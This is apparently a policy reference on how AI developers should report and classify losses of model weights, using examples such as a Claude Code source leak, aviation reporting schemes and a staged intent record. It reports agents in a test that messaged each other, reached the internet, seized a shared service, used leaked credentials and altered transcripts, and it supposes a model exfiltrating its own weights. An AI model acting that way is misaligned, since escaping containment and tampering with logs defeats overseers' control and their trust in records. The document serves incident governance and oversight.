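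The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for investigating such events as accidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised there was no need to stop it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report notes that the company blamed a failure of alignment, meaning the models did not behave as it intended, as much as a failure of security. An investigation of the developer's own decisions would cover all of these failures, some of which a search for a culprit might miss.

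The usual response to an accident is to repair the fault, but that did not work here. OpenAI rebuilt the shared software service on 6 July, after agents had taken control of it. Less than two days later, agents were back on the internet by a different route. A misdirected file does not take a new route after the fault is fixed. If a developer reported Event E as a configuration error, the regulator might reasonably assume that correcting the configuration had ended the danger.

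Treating the event as an attack would bring in people who are used to opponents that adapt. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, which was the right decision given the evidence it had. A company that found an unknown model running on its servers would be in the same position.

The developer's role makes a model that copies its own weights hard to classify. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that ordinary security reporting assumes a malicious attacker and a victim who operates the system. In Event E, the developer is the victim, but it also trained the attacker, set its task and supplied its computers. A report that described the developer only as the victim of a theft would leave out most of what the developer could have done differently. Nobody could be arrested, and there is no obvious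 way to count the attackers. The 700 agents at Hugging Face could be counted as 700 attackers, two models or one company's test. If Event E were included in theft statistics, other developers might spend money on keeping outsiders out, even though the problem started inside.

A separate class avoids these distortions. OpenAI concluded that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its safety or security categories, and it is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its incident response plan. The class might contain only one or two cases for years, but they would be easier to find there than among hundreds of thefts or errors.

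However, nobody can use the class reliably at the start of an investigation. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was or whether a person was directing it. Criminals can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. If a hijacked agent sent out its own weights, or an agent did so because an employee told it to, the event would be a theft with the model as the tool.

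It is probably most practical to report an exfiltration first, with the actor listed as unknown if necessary. As evidence comes in, two further entries would state whether an AI system carried out the transfer and whether a person directed it. The second entry could be "undetermined". Anyone could then count the cases in which an AI system acted and investigators found no human direction. The containment failure would stay in the same record, so the developer would still have to explain it.

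### What to record about an agent

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a security report about an agent should contain. They focused mainly on agents that somebody has attacked, but suggest that their description of the agent could also be used when the AI caused the incident, and give the OpenAI breach as an example.

Their most useful idea is to record what the developer designed beside what actually happened. For the Hugging Face breach, part of such a record might look like this:

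| | By design | During the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between agents | None | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
| Internet access | None | Agents reached the public internet |
| Shared software service | A source of software packages | Also a message board and a route out |
| Source of instructions | The test | The test and other agents |

They also want reports to trace the chain of delegation back to whoever first gave the order. This would help distinguish self-exfiltration from cases involving a hijacked agent or a dishonest employee, but it could take a lot of work. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had been given assignments that came from a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries.

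The list also includes the identity and permissions that an agent was using. At Hugging Face, agents used login details that real users had accidentally exposed online, so investigators relying on the access log alone would have suspected the wrong people. If an agent used an engineer's account to copy its weights, the first report of Event E might record a theft by the engineer.

All this requires detailed logs, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate them. They recommend tamper-resistant storage, which seems well justified after the altered transcripts at OpenAI. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a slow compromise. Its logging rules also don't specify fields for delegation or tool use.

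The logs would be far too long to send to a regulator. METR's team spent about $400,000 in computing credits analysing roughly 1,300 transcripts over six days. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should preserve from the smaller amount it should disclose. The model may also be evidence. METR could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a reasonable precaution, but investigators of Event E would want a secure way to test whether the model would do the same again.

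The list is not specifically about lost weights, so it has no entry for where copies of the model have gone. A developer reporting Event E would need to add whether the outside copy was running, on whose computers, and who had authority to switch it off.

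## Should intent decide what is reported, and who should judge it?

Investigators often find out what happened to the files well before they find out whether anyone intended it. Hugging Face told the police about an attack before it knew that another company's test agents had carried it out. A rule that made it establish intent first would have delayed the call by days. But intent affects what help a developer needs, so lawmakers can't ignore it. They can use intent to decide which losses developers must report and how fast, or they can consider only who may now hold the weights. They can also require an immediate report and let the developer add information about intent as evidence arrives.

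### The case for putting intent first

An intruder who has copied one model (Event A) may still be inside the network, preparing to copy another. The developer needs police and intelligence services, who can trace him, seize his computers and recognise his methods from other break-ins. An employee who has published the wrong file (Event B) is unlikely to be planning another release. Her employer needs to take the file down, correct the publishing procedure and learn from her exactly what she uploaded.

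*AI Security Priorities* supports treating theft as a special problem. It argues that no AI company can handle threats from nation states on its own, and recommends that governments share classified intelligence with the companies. The experts it surveyed rated a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI assets most important, just ahead of better sharing of incident reports.

Deterrence only makes sense for deliberate acts. A government may persuade a foreign intelligence service that stealing weights would do it more harm than good, but no threat of retaliation will stop an engineer from accidentally choosing the wrong setting. Retaliating against another country for what turned out to be a misdirected upload would be a serious mistake.

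Keeping errors away from the police also encourages candour, since the employee in Event B will probably own up sooner to an engineer than to a detective.

To apply an intent-first rule, the developer has to know whether the loss was accidental or deliberate. The rule works well for Events A and B as this reference describes them, because the descriptions state the intent. In Event C, the public storage folder, the developer doesn't know whether anyone stole the weights, so it can't tell which procedure to follow.

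### The case for asking who may hold the weights

A copy of a model can do the same damage however its holder got it. Suppose 200 strangers download the file in Event B, and each has a 1 percent chance of wanting to use it for a serious crime. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an innocent mistake can be more dangerous than a theft. A rule that puts intent first would make the lone intruder in Event A a police matter and treat the public link as an engineering problem.

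Arnold and Llerena argue that what gets reported should depend on how likely it is to change governments' and the public's understanding of risks. They include information that reveals a failure of safety or security. Both a break-in and a mistaken publication reveal such a failure. They also expect the list of reportable events to change, since some kinds of event will be less worth reporting once people understand them well.

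The outcome of Event C is unknown too, so an outcome-first rule has to cover weights that unauthorised people *could* have copied. Even then, the rule doesn't determine how to respond. Closing the folder ends the exposure in Event C, but it would not stop an intruder who still has a working password.

### Reporting first and explaining later

Under a staged rule, the outcome determines whether and when to report an incident, and intent later determines who should join the response. Nuclear regulators already do something like this. American companies usually have an hour to report a loss or theft of nuclear material, and governments class about a quarter of the incidents in the IAEA's database as being of undetermined intent.

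*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes much of the necessary paperwork. The body that receives the first report gives it an identification number, which the developer also uses on its follow-up and final reports. The first report needs to include only what somebody could reasonably know at that point, and the person filling it in marks items such as dates as known, estimated or unknown.

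The proposed template would need some changes to cover lost weights. It has an entry for what the AI system "did or failed to do", but a stolen model may have done nothing. It also has an entry for suspected causes, but no separate one for intent.

The staged approach is the most practical of the three because it doesn't require anyone to know at the start what they will only learn months later. But the first report may contain very little, and the approach only works if someone completes the report later.

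### What a developer gains from each label

A company is usually more comfortable calling a loss an "error", because that suggests that nobody is still inside the network and that the company can fix the problem itself. Under an intent-first law, it could also mean a later deadline and no police involvement. A developer can benefit from this without lying, by describing the first mistake it finds and not looking very hard for anything else.

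Developers can also have an incentive to describe an error as a theft. A developer that left its weights in a public folder might prefer to emphasize the sophisticated criminals who found them, because calling the loss a "theft" presents the company as a victim. If the law treats errors and thefts differently, developers will apply the label with lighter consequences to too many cases.

A leak at Anthropic on 31 March 2026 is a useful example of an incident labelled an "error". It exposed the source code of Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software. Business Today's *'Biggest AI leak of 2026'?* (2026) notes that it did not include model weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update accidentally contained a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, who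 co-founded a security company, quickly found the archive, and within hours other people had copied the code across GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Claude Code leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". No public evidence contradicts that account. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the release process had "a few manual steps" and that the company had got one wrong, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026).

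Whether Anthropic's source code leak was a "security breach" depends on the definition. In everyday speech, the phrase suggests that somebody broke in, and nobody did. Verizon's definition doesn't require a break-in, so an analyst using it could record the leak as a breach caused by error. Anthropic's statement gave the cause and also acknowledged that source code had got out. A form with a single box for "error" or "breach" would have kept only the cause.

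Suppose a similar archive had contained weights. The same statement could have been just as accurate, and if the law required reports only of "security breaches", the regulator might never have received a report. The weights' size would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. The leaked code took up about 57 megabytes, and Kimi K3's weights are about 27,000 times larger. But the update only had to contain a pointer to the archive, and a larger archive does not need a longer pointer.

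The leak also shows why a regulator might want errors reported. Fortune had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic had inadvertently made close to 3,000 files public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. Dunya News' *Anthropic releases part of AI tool source code in 'error'*, an AFP report, adds that the source code of an earlier version of Claude Code had become public in February 2025. A regulator that received only reports of thefts would have missed all three events. With reports of all three, it could have asked whether the company's checks before publication were good enough, and whether the company also used them for weights.

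Correcting the release process did not remove the copies. GitHub took down thousands of them at Anthropic's request, Business Standard reports, but Anthropic then scaled back the requests, saying they had affected more projects than it intended. Calling the release an error was accurate, but it did little to help decide how to respond to the people who acted afterwards.

### Protection for people who admit mistakes

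American aviation encourages candour by letting people report to an agency other than the regulator. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and arranged for NASA, the American space agency, to receive the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that this keeps reporters anonymous and so brings in more information. NASA removes identifying details and returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as a receipt. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement.

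The receipt becomes useful if the FAA learns about a violation from somebody else. It may still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine him or suspend his certificate if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years.
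- He can prove that he reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

Crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA tells people not to send in reports of them, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names attached.

A pilot therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone that he made an honest mistake before reporting it. NASA screens reports for crimes and accidents, but it doesn't decide whether he deserves a penalty. The FAA considers that later, and only if it has a case against him from a source other than his report.

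A similar protection would suit employees of AI companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were not losses of weights, but the employee in Event B may well notice her mistake before any software does. The FAA's waiver restrains only the FAA, and she probably fears her employer more than a regulator, so an AI version would have to stop the company from punishing her for a prompt and honest report.

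Anonymous reporting like NASA's would suit the companies themselves much less well. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many pilots, but so few companies train frontier models that a description of the model and its storage system could identify the developer. Anonymity would also defeat much of the purpose of reporting, since a regulator responding to lost weights needs to know which model is missing and shouldn't have to wait ten days to find out.

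The leniency offered to pilots who report also excludes accidents. A pilot who reports a near collision helps prevent a future crash. Once strangers have downloaded the weights in Event B, the loss has already occurred, so the event is closer to a crash than to a near miss. A company that found the open folder in Event C and could prove that nobody had used it would have a better claim to leniency.

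The FAA's programme does not replace any report that other rules require, and an AI programme could work the same way. Employees could report mistakes confidentially to an independent body, while the company would still have to report lost weights under its own name. A regulator might reduce the penalty for the original mistake if the company reported it quickly. Full immunity for inadvertent losses would give companies too strong a reason to describe every loss as inadvertent.

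### Who should judge intent?

The developer has to make the first assessment because it has the logs and the staff who can interpret them. It should not make the final one, because the result may affect its penalties, reputation and customers' trust.

An outside investigator needs to be independent in practice as well as on paper. NASA bars the analysts who read its aviation reports from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines, and recruits many of them from retired pilots, controllers and mechanics. AI security is a young field with few retired experts, and the people who understand it best often work for the developers or sell services to them. *AI Security Priorities*, for example, discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which provides security assessments to frontier AI laboratories and could benefit from some of the paper's recommendations.

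A government agency would have fewer conflicts of that kind. Ortega's proposal would let one agency both investigate and order changes, but the aviation system it draws on divides this work between the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates, and the FAA, which makes any new rules. This division seems worth copying for judging intent, because employees are likely to speak more freely to an investigator who can't fine their company.

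The agency would also need enough expertise. Arnold and Llerena doubt that American states have the resources to deal with threats to national security, and expect the federal government to take the lead. They suggest that outside auditors could do the detailed fact-finding after an incident such as the Hugging Face breach.

The police and the courts would still decide whether anyone had committed a crime. Their conclusions may differ from the investigator's without either being wrong. A prosecutor might drop a case because she can't prove the downloader's intent beyond reasonable doubt, while the investigator still thinks theft is the most likely explanation. A report should therefore name whoever made each judgement.

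### A minimal record, filled in for Event C

The record below is an illustration created for this reference, and no law or agency uses it. It has seven entries: what was reachable, what was copied, the first cause, each later actor, each person's intent with a level of confidence, who judged that intent, and the date of the next review.

The confidence levels need definitions, or each developer will invent its own. "Low" could mean that the evidence slightly favours one explanation, "medium" that it clearly favours one but a realistic alternative remains, and "high" that independent evidence has ruled out the realistic alternatives. If the evidence favours no explanation, the entry is "undetermined".

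In the example, the developer finds the public folder after nine days and has logs for seven of them. The first two dates follow Ortega's 24-hour limit and California's 15-day deadline, and the third allows time for an investigation.

| Entry | After 24 hours | After 15 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was reachable | All the weights of one model, for nine days | No change | No change |
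| What was copied | Unknown | At least one complete copy | No change |
| First cause | An engineer chose the wrong setting | No change | No change |
| Later actors | None known | One unidentified downloader | The same downloader, whom police have now identified |
| Intent | Engineer: mistake, medium confidence. Any downloader: undetermined | Engineer: no change. Downloader: undetermined | Engineer: no change. Downloader: deliberate theft, high confidence |
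| Who judged it | The developer | The developer | Engineer: the developer. Downloader: the police |
| Next review | Day 15 | Day 90 | Day 180 |

By day 15 the developer has found a complete download in its logs. By day 90 the police have caught the downloader offering the weights for sale and have messages showing that he knew he had no right to them. Other entries change only because they depend on those findings. The first cause is an error on all three dates, so a report of "human error" on the first day would have been accurate, but if the developer had then closed the case, nobody would have looked for the seller.

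For the same events, the date of the first report depends on the rule. If the developer had to report only deliberate losses, its first report might come on day 90, but only if the police were investigating, which they probably would not have been. If it had to report only confirmed copying, the first report would come on day 15. Under a staged rule, or an outcome-first rule that covers exposure, the regulator would hear on the first day.

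The day-90 finding could instead have been that the downloader was an automated program that saves whatever it finds on the public internet, and that its operator didn't know what the file was. The intent entry would then record no theft, but the copy would still exist. The developer would have to find out whether anyone else had used it and ask the operator to delete it. The two days without logs would be a problem in either case, which is why the entry gives the number of copies as "at least one".

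### Objections to early reports

The most obvious objection is that most early reports would be false alarms. If one exposure in ten leads to copying, nine reports in ten will concern weights that nobody copied. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that a large number of alerts can overwhelm the people who check them. It recommends ranking alerts and removing duplicates, but forbids any filter that could hide the most serious ones.

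A regulator could apply the same idea by requiring immediate reports only when unauthorised people could have obtained a usable copy of a frontier model. Smaller permission errors could go on a batch form like the IAEA's. The nine harmless reports could still be useful, because if six of them involved the same default setting, the regulator could warn everyone who used it.

Secrecy is a stronger objection when a thief is still active. The police may want to watch him secretly, and he may be able to read the developer's email. But these concerns mostly affect who should see a report and how the developer should send it. The developer could telephone the regulator, and the police could ask for the entries about later actors to stay sealed until the next review.

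Other developers could still get a warning. NASA removes the identifying details from urgent safety information, then promptly passes it to the FAA and other interested parties. An AI regulator could describe a dangerous storage setting without mentioning the theft. Some readers might guess which company was involved, so the police would occasionally have a good reason to delay even that warning.

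Staged reports could also inflate the statistics. Event C starts as an exposure and becomes a theft, so a careless analyst might count it as one of each. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists when an incident begins and ends as an open question. A reasonable rule for weights would be to start a new incident only when a new failure lets the weights out. Ten downloads from the same folder would be one incident with ten later actors, and a break-in the following month would be a second.

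Under this rule, the thousands of copies of Claude Code's source would count as one incident, and Anthropic's exposure of internal files a few days earlier would count as another. Analysts could still count thefts, errors and exposures separately, as long as they did not add those figures together and call the total "incidents". If a developer and its cloud provider both reported Event C, the regulator would have to match the two reports and file them under one incident number.

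The last objection is that a developer that disliked both "error" and "theft" could choose "undetermined" on the first day and never return to the question. A review date helps, but the company could still write "no change" every three months. At each review, it should have to state what it has checked since the last one, what evidence is missing, and whether that evidence still exists. After the second review, someone outside the company should examine the logs and make their own judgement.

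It would help even more to give a developer with an undetermined loss the same duties as one with a confirmed theft, such as preserving evidence, cooperating with the police and looking for copies. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving the question open. This could push some developers to declare an error too early, so an outsider should also have to agree to any change from "undetermined" to "error". Some cases will remain undetermined even after a thorough investigation. A developer that has kept its logs, let an independent investigator read them and still can't tell whether there was a theft should be able to say so without a penalty.
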